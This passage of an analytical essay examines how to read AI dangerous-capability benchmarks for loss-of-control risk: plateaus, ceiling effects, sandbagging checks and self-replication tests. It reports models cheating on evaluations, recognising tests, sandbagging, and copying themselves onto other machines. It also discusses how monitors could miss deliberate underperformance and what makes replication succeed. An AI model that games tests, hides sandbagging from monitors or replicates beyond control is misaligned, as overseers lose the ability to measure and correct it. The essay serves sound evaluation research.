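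Those models are now old, but newer work suggests the same about abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They found that a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour, were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to others of their own kind. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

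They also found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree, often more than benchmarks on the same subject. A shared format is therefore a second reason that two slopes may provide overlapping evidence. RepliBench and AISI's cyber suite both give a model a computer and a long task, so their scores may agree partly because of the format.

Desai and colleagues suggest that researchers remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. For a single score, the calculation is

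surprise = (s − r × g) / √(1 − r²)

where s is the rise in the dangerous-ability score, g is the rise in general capability and r is the correlation between them. All the rises are in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.85 and general capability has risen by 1. If the dangerous-ability score has also risen by 1, the surprise is only 0.28, which is well within the noise. Had the score risen by 1 while general capability stood still, the surprise would be 1.9. None of these studies covers RepliBench or Google DeepMind's stealth challenges, so 0.85 is a guess borrowed from the weapons tests. They also compare different models rather than following progress over time.

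Correlations from small groups of models can be badly wrong, so an estimate of r can be unreliable for a suite that has been run on only a few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether recorded agent runs were unsafe. The share of harmless runs that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models. The correlation also depended on the metric. It was 0.76 across the same 20 models when Wang and colleagues used the benchmark's official score, which gives credit for catching unsafe runs.

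Two papers disagree about whether models' ability to recognise tests, a part of situational awareness, grows predictably with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that it does, after studying 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) measured how well a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was in a test, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the figure fell from 0.76 for the smallest model to 0.59 for the largest. In the Qwen 2.5 family, it rose, fell and partly recovered as the models got larger.

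The earlier study left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous, and it tested Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2. Its smooth trend may therefore depend on which families it included. It is also unclear what such tests measure. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and found that those on situational awareness had not separated self-knowledge from memorised facts. If models score higher because they have memorised more, the rise reflects general progress rather than greater self-knowledge.

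General capability scores overlap much less with measures of what models choose to do. *PropensityBench* (2025), which covers self-proliferation among other dangers, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. General ability correlated strongly with whether an agent did anything relevant at a risky moment (0.91), but only weakly with whether it then chose the safe action (0.24). The study covered only eight models, so the true value of the second correlation could be anything from moderately negative to strongly positive. Ren and colleagues found a clearer link in 2024, with more capable models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, so the relationship may differ from one tendency to another.

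Safeguards also have little connection to general capability, which explained about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks on their safeguards in the UK AI Security Institute's data. So of the three factors in the formula for harm, only the first, the chance that a model is able to escape control, clearly rises with general progress. An analyst who has followed that progress should treat most of the rise in replication scores as information she already had. She still needs separate evidence on whether a model would try to escape control and whether anyone would stop it.

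For someone who has ignored general progress, the replication scores are new evidence, and the overlap is no reason to dismiss them.

### Does a smooth slope give warning?

The best argument for taking comfort in smooth growth is that it gives people time. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or foresee an ability and when malicious people can use it. Governments and companies can use that time to strengthen their defences.

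The buffer can be short. AISI found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, matched the cyber performance that the best closed models had reached four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. At the February pace, the time horizon more than doubles in six months.

The idea also fits misuse better than loss of control. A criminal has to wait until a dangerous ability becomes cheap, but a system that escapes its developer's control might be the first model with the ability. The warning would then have to come from earlier, weaker models, and its length would depend on how fast the time horizon grows. The time horizon takes 24 months to grow eightfold if it doubles every eight months, and 14 months if it doubles every 4.7. A government that planned in November 2025 for two years of preparation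 would have found by February that it had ten months less.

Critics of this argument reply that harm need not grow smoothly just because scores do. Suppose monitors catch 99.9% of a system's attempts to act against its instructions, and 99% of the attempts by a somewhat better one. The detection rate has hardly changed, but ten times as many attempts now succeed. Before that, ability might have risen steadily without causing any visible harm.

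In AISI's cyber tests, giving models more tokens brought uneven returns. Success rates on the short tasks climbed steadily, but no model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Jumps can also happen between public releases. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, and AISI concluded that large gains don't always require a new model.

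Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on the studies available, meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious limitations. They warn that weak evidence at one level of capability does not limit the risk at a higher one, and the studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Some of the dynamics that theorists worry about may appear only in models more capable than those tested.

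The reply is a strong argument against the idea that harm will grow in small stages, each giving time to prepare for the next. It is a weaker argument against the claim that rising scores give warning, because the scores for separate steps can rise well before any harm occurs. But the warning is useful only to people who act on the scores. If a developer waits for a minor accident before strengthening its safeguards, its first accident may be a major one.

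## Does a plateau show the limit of the model or of the test?

A plateau near the top or bottom of the scale usually shows the limit of the test. A plateau in the middle is better evidence that the models have stopped improving, but only once evaluators have ruled out several other possible causes.

People who distrust plateaus point to many ways a score could stay flat while ability kept rising. Models may already solve nearly all the tasks, or still fail nearly all of them. Some tasks may be faulty and give no credit for a correct solution. The evaluators may have allowed too little computing power or supplied poor tools. The models may refuse some tasks, behave differently because they recognise a test, or underperform on purpose.

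Several of these causes can lower scores without flattening the trend. If poor tools take ten points off every generation's score, the whole series moves down but keeps its slope. These causes produce a plateau only if the loss grows about as fast as ability does, or if they cap the score. So a critic who attributes a plateau to the test must show that one of these happened, not just that the test understates what models can do.

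### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A ceiling effect occurs when models solve so many tasks that the score can't show further improvement, and a floor effect when they fail so many that it can't show early improvement. A test's information about a model's ability is the sum of p × (1 − p) over its tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving each one. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the sum is 100 × 0.25, or 25. If it has a 95% chance on each, the sum is only 4.75, and evaluators would need about 526 such tasks to measure its ability as precisely as in the first case.

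Suppose the next generation gains one unit of ability. If the current expected score on a 100-task suite is 50%, it rises to 73%, and the chance that the suite shows no gain is under one in a thousand. If the current expected score is 95%, it rises only to about 98%, and the chance that the suite shows no gain is about 15%.

A score of 5% carries as little information about ability as a score of 95%, but a floor effect tends to end as models improve. One more unit of ability raises a score of 5% to 12.5%, and a second raises it to 28%. The same two units raise a score of 95% to 98% and then 99.3%, further into the range where the suite measures poorly. A long plateau at 5% is therefore better evidence of a stall than an equally long one at 95%. The exception is a suite so hard that models score a fraction of 1%, where several generations of steady progress may pass without a visible gain.

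An average can also hide floor and ceiling effects at the same time. If a model always solves half the tasks and always fails the other half, it scores 50%, but p × (1 − p) is zero for every task and a small gain in ability doesn't change the score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* contains a partial example. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks about half the time, the group carried only a third of the information that its average would suggest. METR normally runs each task six times, so some of the "always" results may be less certain than they look. A model with a 90% success rate on a task gets six out of six about half the time. A plateau at 45% can still involve floor and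 ceiling effects, and an analyst needs the results for each task to find out.

### How METR's time horizon reached its ceiling

METR's time horizon is the best documented case of a ceiling. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures on software tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR used this measure when judging whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, raised the risk of rogue replication, so it bears directly on loss of control.

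METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves to place the crossing point. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 minutes to 320, but the upper end of its confidence interval fell from 1,268 minutes to 729. METR warned that the new suite still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

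The next models soon became too capable for the enlarged suite to measure reliably. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. When METR added the model to its public chart in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

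In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 1.3 doublings above 16 hours. On the old suite, METR could have said little more about Astra than about Mythos Preview, and a reader of the chart might have seen a plateau.

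The mix of tasks also affects the slope. When METR ran older models on the January suite, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated growth between the two rose from about 16-fold to about 59-fold, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

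### Faulty tasks and disputed marking

Faulty tasks can cap a score. If eight tasks in 100 have marking errors that reject correct solutions, a perfect model scores 92%, and a plateau at 92% looks as though the last few problems were too hard for the models. Faulty tasks also make up a larger share of the failures as scores rise, from eight of 50 when a model scores 50% to eight of ten when it scores 90%, so checking the failures becomes more worthwhile.

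METR's January revision gives an idea of how common faults are in a carefully built suite. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, about a third of a suite from which it had already published results. The reason was usually a confusing description, a marking error, or a loophole that let a model earn credit without doing the work. Loopholes raise scores, so the share of tasks with faults that could have held scores down was smaller than a third. METR doesn't count each kind of fault separately, so the exact share is unknown.

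In June 2026 a different problem of marking produced an apparent plateau. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic tools. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it marked these runs:

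| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that, under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The standard rule gives something like a lower bound, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Someone who plotted only that figure would have concluded that progress had stopped. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from the long-term trend and Sol's other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing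 models.

The standard rule has another drawback for assessing loss-of-control risk. Breaking into a test's scoring system takes some of the skills an AI would need to get past other restrictions, but the rule lowers the score of an AI that shows them. METR described the cheating separately, which seems the right remedy.

### Budgets, tools and refusals

The UK AI Security Institute says it may underestimate what models can do because it often has no access to the tools for training a model further, it doesn't give models the largest possible computing budget, and it doesn't always build special scaffolding for them.

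The institute has measured how much scaffolding can raise a model's scores. Two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unimproved version needed. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, the best scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. Historically, new models with minimal scaffolding have failed to match the previous generation's best set-up. An evaluator who tested the old model with its best scaffolding and the new one with minimal scaffolding would have recorded a plateau or a decline.

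If evaluators use the same scaffolding throughout, the loss in measured performance may be about equal for each generation and leave the slope intact. A fixed token limit is more likely to flatten a series. The institute's cyber tests showed that longer tasks need more tokens and that newer models make better use of large budgets, so the same limit lowers measured performance more with each generation. After each evaluation, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, which takes little effort and helps avoid mistaking a plateau caused by the budget for a limit of the model.

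Refusals, which the institute saw in some RepliBench runs, cap the score at the share of tasks the model attempts. If developers train each generation to be more cautious, refusals could increase and offset gains in ability. But refusals are fairly easy to find because they appear in the transcript. Evaluators can override them, as METR's overseers did in 2023, or ask for a version of the model with fewer restrictions. For its tests of Sol, METR received both the final model and one that OpenAI called "railfree".

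### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that underperforms on purpose has a reason to hide it. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose. This is stronger evidence against sandbagging as the cause of a plateau than against sandbagging in general. To cancel a ten-point gain, a model would have to spoil at least 10% of its runs, or 270 in 2,700. Even if the institute's monitor had only a 1.1% chance of recognising each spoiled run, it would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one.

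The calculation has two weak points. It assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but a model that had learned never to write such plans down would evade the monitor every time. It also assumes that the sandbagging was spread over all the transcripts. If a model held back only on the few tasks that looked dangerous, there would have been far fewer sandbagged runs to find.

METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. The review also caught many cases of cheating, so it could detect at least some kinds of misbehaviour.

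Researchers have shown that models can sandbag when told to, doing badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, and subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. The institute tried to catch sandbagging with a monitor that reads the model's output and a classifier that looks for signs of deception in its internal activity. With small models, the classifier worked well on tasks of all difficulties, while the monitor became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model using tools on a more complex task, both became less accurate, possibly because honest mistakes are also more common on such tasks. Models trained to imitate weaker ones were harder to catch than models simply told to sandbag. These methods are therefore least reliable on the long, realistic tasks that matter most for replication and stealth.

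The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence that they hold back. In a few of its own runs, the institute found that models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. METR observed substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Gemini 3.7 Flash could also tell when it was in a test. But recognising a test can raise or lower a score, since a model may refuse to continue or may look for the marking code and score higher than it should. Recognition would explain a plateau only if it lowered the score by more in each new generation, and nobody has shown that it does.

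The model Sol cheated and concealed things fairly overtly, and OpenAI caught and reported it. METR takes this as a sign that worse tendencies would also have come to light. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is consistent, since it doesn't treat misbehaviour and its absence as evidence for the same conclusion. But it means that a clean record could come from a model that behaves well or from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks that distinguishing the two requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and can't be done with ordinary pre-release tests.

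### The case for a real limit

Some plateaus probably show a limit of the models. If a score stays well below the maximum while evaluators try hard to raise it and general capability keeps growing, the simplest explanation is that the models lack something the tasks require.

Recent tests of judgement give this view some support. METR's November update included tasks whose results a machine can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capabilities index,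 met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

One plausible cause is that developers improve models largely by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test designers also prefer tasks with a clear pass or fail, and that benchmarks therefore greatly overstate what models can do at work. On this account, the rising scores are the artefacts rather than the plateaus, and the poor results on messy tasks are the better guide to ability.

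Low scores like these do not establish a plateau, though. A count of zero useful evaluations is a floor score, so it doesn't show how close the models came. Where results have been tracked over time, they are rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, the gains are about 1.0 and 1.3 units in seven months, which is hardly slow. Naam replies that the length of task the agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. That may be true, but it concerns how fast progress is, not whether it has stopped. Success rates in OpenAI's data also vary widely by type of work, from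 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so a respectable average can hide a persistent weakness in one area.

Among tests of replication and stealth, Google DeepMind's stealth challenges come closest to showing a real limit of the models. Scores stayed low while the models improved at cybersecurity and situational awareness, and Deep Think mode's extra reasoning did not raise them. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of challenges. With only four, passing one more raises the score by 25 percentage points, and a model could improve on all of them without passing any. The original study also took no measures against sandbagging. Still, the stealth plateau probably reflects a real weakness of these models. RepliBench has no comparable plateau because its published average rose throughout the period it covers.

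The situational awareness challenges show that a plateau can end quickly even when it reflects a real limit of the model. In 2025, scores on these challenges were as flat as the stealth scores, but they rose sharply in February 2026. Models did much better once researchers told them about the relevant settings, so the earlier failures weren't due to a broken test. Nine of the eleven challenges depended on noticing such settings. When many tasks require the same missing skill, scores on all of them can stay low and then rise together once a model acquires it.

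A real limit in the tested models may therefore not apply to the next one. An analyst can roughly estimate the chance that a plateau continues with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts it at (n + 1) / (n + 2) after n repetitions. The stealth scores have shown no gain at three readings in a row, so the rule gives an 80% chance that the next will show none either. The remaining 20% chance of a gain is high if a safety argument depends on the plateau continuing.

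### Checks that separate the explanations

Each explanation for a flat score predicts a different response when evaluators change something about the test.

| Explanation | Check | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Models solve nearly all the tasks | Add harder tasks | Newer models do better than older ones on the additions |
| Models fail nearly all the tasks | Add easier tasks or give credit for partial success | Gains appear on the easier steps |
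| Faulty tasks | Audit the failed items | Some failures are correct solutions, and the score rises after repair |
| Too little budget or poor scaffolding | Raise the token limit and improve the tools | Newer models gain more than older ones |
| Refusals | Read the transcripts and test a version with fewer restrictions | The failures are refusals, and many disappear |
| Sandbagging or a reaction to being tested | Train the model further on a few solved examples | The score jumps after very little training |
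| A real limit | All of the above | The score barely moves, while general indices keep rising |

Reading transcripts of the failures is the easiest check, and it can show whether faulty marking, refusals or exhausted budgets explain the plateau. Harder tasks are the most useful addition at the top of the scale, but they take time to build. METR took about six months after its May warning to publish longer ones.

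Further training is the most direct check for sandbagging. A model that is withholding an ability should show it after training on only a few examples, while a model that lacks the ability should learn slowly, and mostly on tasks like those in the examples. More training makes the two cases harder to tell apart, because it may create the ability that the evaluators wanted to detect. The check also depends on the developer's cooperation, since outsiders often can't train the model.

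An analyst can check whether the models have improved at anything by comparing the suite with a general index, ideally one that covers related abilities. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An analyst who moved from Fable 5.1 to Astra would have seen a rise on the general index and a fall on a coding suite, even though neither measure was faulty.

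General indices also lean towards tasks that are easy to mark. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the benchmark index the company uses had risen 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement. If so, a flat score on an ability that is harder to mark, alongside a steeply rising general index, could mean that the ability really has lagged.

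### Plateaus at 5%, 45% and 95%

An example shows how much the height of a plateau matters. Suppose evaluators give two successive models one attempt at each of the same 100 equally hard tasks, and call the result flat if the scores differ by no more than five points. They compare the hypothesis that ability has stalled with the hypothesis that it has risen by one unit.

| Plateau at | Chance of a flat result if ability stalled | Chance if ability rose by one unit | Likelihood ratio for a stall | The same, with a 10% chance of a hidden cap |
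|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 31% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 45% | 57% | 0.3% | About 170 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 93% | 83% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The fourth column assumes a perfect test, so the 170 is far too high for any real suite. The last column includes a 10% chance that something else, such as a token limit, growing refusals or a split between trivial and impossible tasks, would have kept the score flat even if ability had risen. Allowing for this hidden cap lowers the ratio at 45% to 9.5. If the chance of a hidden cap is c, a plateau's ratio cannot exceed 1/c. Checks that cut that chance from 10% to 2% would raise the ratio at 45% to about 39 but would hardly change the ratio at 95%.

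An analyst who starts with a 50% probability that ability has stalled would raise it to about 72% after the plateau at 5%, 90% after the one at 45% and 52% after the one at 95%. These probabilities cover only whether ability has stopped rising. Risk also depends on the height of the plateau, because a model that has stalled at 95% can already do nearly everything in the suite, far more than one that has stalled at 5%.

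## Do only end-to-end thresholds matter?

People who trust only end-to-end tests point out that a plan with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails. A model that can rent a server but can't keep a copy of itself running there has not replicated. On this view, a component score shows only that models can do things that are harmless on their own, and an analyst should hardly change her estimate of the risk until a model completes the whole sequence.

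The people who build component tests accept much of this. AISI does not claim that a model that passed every RepliBench task could replicate from start to finish, and it wants end-to-end tests in realistic security environments. AISI also says that even its expert-level cyber tasks test single skills, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across several machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks.

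A model can score well on every step and still have almost no chance of completing the sequence. But scores on individual steps are still informative, because a very low score on a necessary step can rule out success, and rising scores help predict when success will become likely.

### Multiplying the steps

If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance of completing them all is the product of their success rates:

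P(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A model that succeeds at each of ten steps 60% of the time completes all ten in 0.6% of its attempts. At 90% per step it completes all ten 35% of the time, and at 99% per step, 90% of the time. Raising the per-step success rate by half, from 60% to 90%, therefore makes the model nearly 60 times as likely to complete the sequence.

Real steps are rarely independent, and this can change the answer a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds at four steps 90, 90, 50 and 40% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all four in 16% of attempts. It can't complete the sequence more often than it succeeds at the weakest step, so the highest possible figure is 40%. That would happen if every attempt that got the hardest step right also got the others right. The lowest possible figure is zero. The four failure rates are 10, 10, 50 and 60%, which add up to 130%,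 so if the failures fell in different attempts they could spoil every one. In general:

max(0, sum of the success rates − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ lowest success rate

The limits for ten equally hard steps show where component scores are informative and where they aren't.

| Success rate on each of ten steps | All ten, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 60% |
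| 90% | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |

The best models on RepliBench averaged roughly 60% by summer 2025. With that success rate at each step, the chance of completing the sequence could be anything from zero to 60%. At 99% per step, it is at least 90%, however failures at different steps are correlated. So the view that only end-to-end thresholds matter is about right when component scores are middling, but wrong when they are very high.

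Success at one step can make success at another more or less likely. A model that has understood a network correctly will probably do better at every later step on it, which raises its chance of completing the sequence. But TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's argument that a self-copying AI program has to trade speed against stealth, because sending files of several gigabytes to each new device leaves noticeable traces in network traffic. A model might therefore score well on replication and stealth in separate tests, yet do badly when it has to replicate without anyone noticing.

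Component tests also give the model a clean starting point. If the task is to install software on a rented server, the evaluators supply a working server. In a real sequence, the model starts from whatever its earlier steps left behind, which may include a half-broken configuration or a useful password. The limits above strictly apply only to steps in the same run, so scores from separate tests can fall outside them.

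### Retries and recovery

So far the model has had one attempt at each step. A program that fails to install something can usually read the error message and try again. With k independent attempts, its chance of getting past a step rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula behind AISI's ten-attempt scores. With three attempts at each step, the success rates in the four-step example become 99.9, 99.9, 87.5 and 78.4%, and the model's chance of completing the sequence rises from 16% to 68%. For ten steps at 60% each, three attempts per step raise the chance from 0.6% to 52%. Five attempts raise it to 90%, the same as for a model that gets one attempt per step and succeeds at each step 99% of the time.

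Some failures end the run, however, because they set off an alarm or lock an account. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of doing so, and the model can otherwise keep trying. Its chance of getting past a step is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If a model has a 60% chance of success on each attempt at a step, its chance of completing ten steps is 94% when d is 1%, 52% when d is 10%, and about 6% when d is 50%. The model's skill at each step is the same in all three cases, but the chance that somebody notices a failure changes, and that depends on both the model's stealth and the defenders. On a test network where failed attempts have no consequences, d is zero, and a persistent model with enough time will eventually get past every step it has any chance of completing.

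A system that copies itself can also spread its attempts over many machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes a 2026 paper which found that an AI worm's individual break-in attempts were fragile but the worm as a whole was resilient, because many copies were trying at once. If 6% of a copy's attempts on new machines succeed, it replaces itself by making about 17 attempts before somebody removes it, and the number of copies grows if it makes more. A low success rate per attempt is therefore not very reassuring when a system can easily make many attempts.

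Attempts may also improve with experience. In Anthropic's replication study of October 2026, copies of a model left debugging notes for their successors. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事*, the notes raised the success rate for setting up a model on a new machine from 45% to as much as 84%. If four installations in a row were independent, the chance that all of them succeed would rise from 4% to at most 50%.

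### Tests of whole sequences

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, is one of the most demanding published tests. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and The Decoder reports that a later version finished 6 of 10. With samples this small, the later version would have a lead at least this large about 18% of the time by chance if the two were equally good.

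The results support the end-to-end view in one respect. On AISI's tests of single cyber skills, Mythos Preview was not very different from other recent leading models. It stood out because it could chain the skills together, which an analyst looking only at the separate skills would have missed.

The average number of steps completed is also a poor guide to whether a model will finish. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every step and had stopped at its first failure, that average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step and 22% for a full run. It would then have had a 91% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, but no model finished before Mythos Preview. More likely, a few steps were much harder for it than the rest.

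The security firm Irregular found a similar difference between single skills and sequences in open-weight models. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did better on short technical tasks than on multi-stage scenarios or open-ended research. Its successor, GLM-5.3, completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and the scenarios required the model to recover from failed approaches.

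Successes can also overstate a model's skill. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 had to find weaknesses that the evaluators had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had memorized in training contributed to the answer. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what has changed without being good at finding weaknesses. Tests of whole sequences have the same problem if their simulated networks contain software from the model's training data.

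In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a study of self-replication by AI models. Euronews (2026) reported the claim that it was the first known demonstration of its kind. The researchers told models to break into other computers on a closed network and run working copies of themselves there. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with only 27 billion parameters, each succeeded in 33%. The study did not test whether models would replicate unprompted.

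In its February 2026 risk report, Shanghai AI Laboratory put leading models in escape scenarios and looked for dangerous failures, such as multiplying their own resources or acting to survive. Whether a model acts to survive depends partly on its propensities, so an analyst shouldn't treat these tests as another measure of the ability that Palisade tested.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across cheap household devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and GLM-5.2 was the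 only tested open-weight model that did so, as Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports.

GLM-5.2 was tested on a network of eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Its success rate was therefore 98% per machine (39 of 40) but 80% per complete trial.

| Test | Whole sequence | Simplifications | Result |
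|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (AISI) | 32 steps to the takeover of a company network | Simulated network | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, a later version 6 of 10 |
| Multi-stage scenarios (Irregular) | 13 attacks with dependent stages | Simulated networks | GLM-5.3 completed three at least once each |
| Palisade Research's study | Breaking into a computer and starting a copy there | Planted weaknesses; Claude and GPT models copied a different model | Opus 4.6 81%, GPT-5.4 33%, Qwen3.6-27B 33% |
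| Anthropic's study (Zhou and Freeman) | Spreading a model to eight machines | Trivial break-in; GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and spread a smaller model | All eight machines in four of five trials |

### Soft targets and large files

Outside experts mostly accepted that the models had done what the researchers reported, but doubted that the models could do it elsewhere. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, thought Palisade's study was probably the first in which a model had exploited weaknesses to copy itself onto a new server. But in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compared the test environments to "soft jelly", and noted that Palisade had planted the weaknesses. He expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication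 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting out of control on its own.

O'Reilly also thought the models' size would make them easy to detect, because sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Anthropic's study answers this only in part. The small models, which would be easier to hide, couldn't complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 could, but it has 750 billion parameters and is much too big for a TV box. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile commentary on the study, points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a small Llama model on each target.

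Strictly, self-replication means that a system copies itself. Palisade's Qwen models did this by copying their own weights. The Claude and GPT models in that study did not copy themselves. They have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead, which skips the stage of obtaining the weights. GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either, since it spread Llama.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, raised a related objection. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he called "self-replicating" somewhat of a misnomer for what Anthropic had shown. He expects a real AI botnet to give each device a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, rather than a copy of the whole system. Engadget also points out that the break-in was trivial and the network was emulated. Bailey expects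 self-replicating models to appear, but he thinks they will mainly change who does the work of building botnets.

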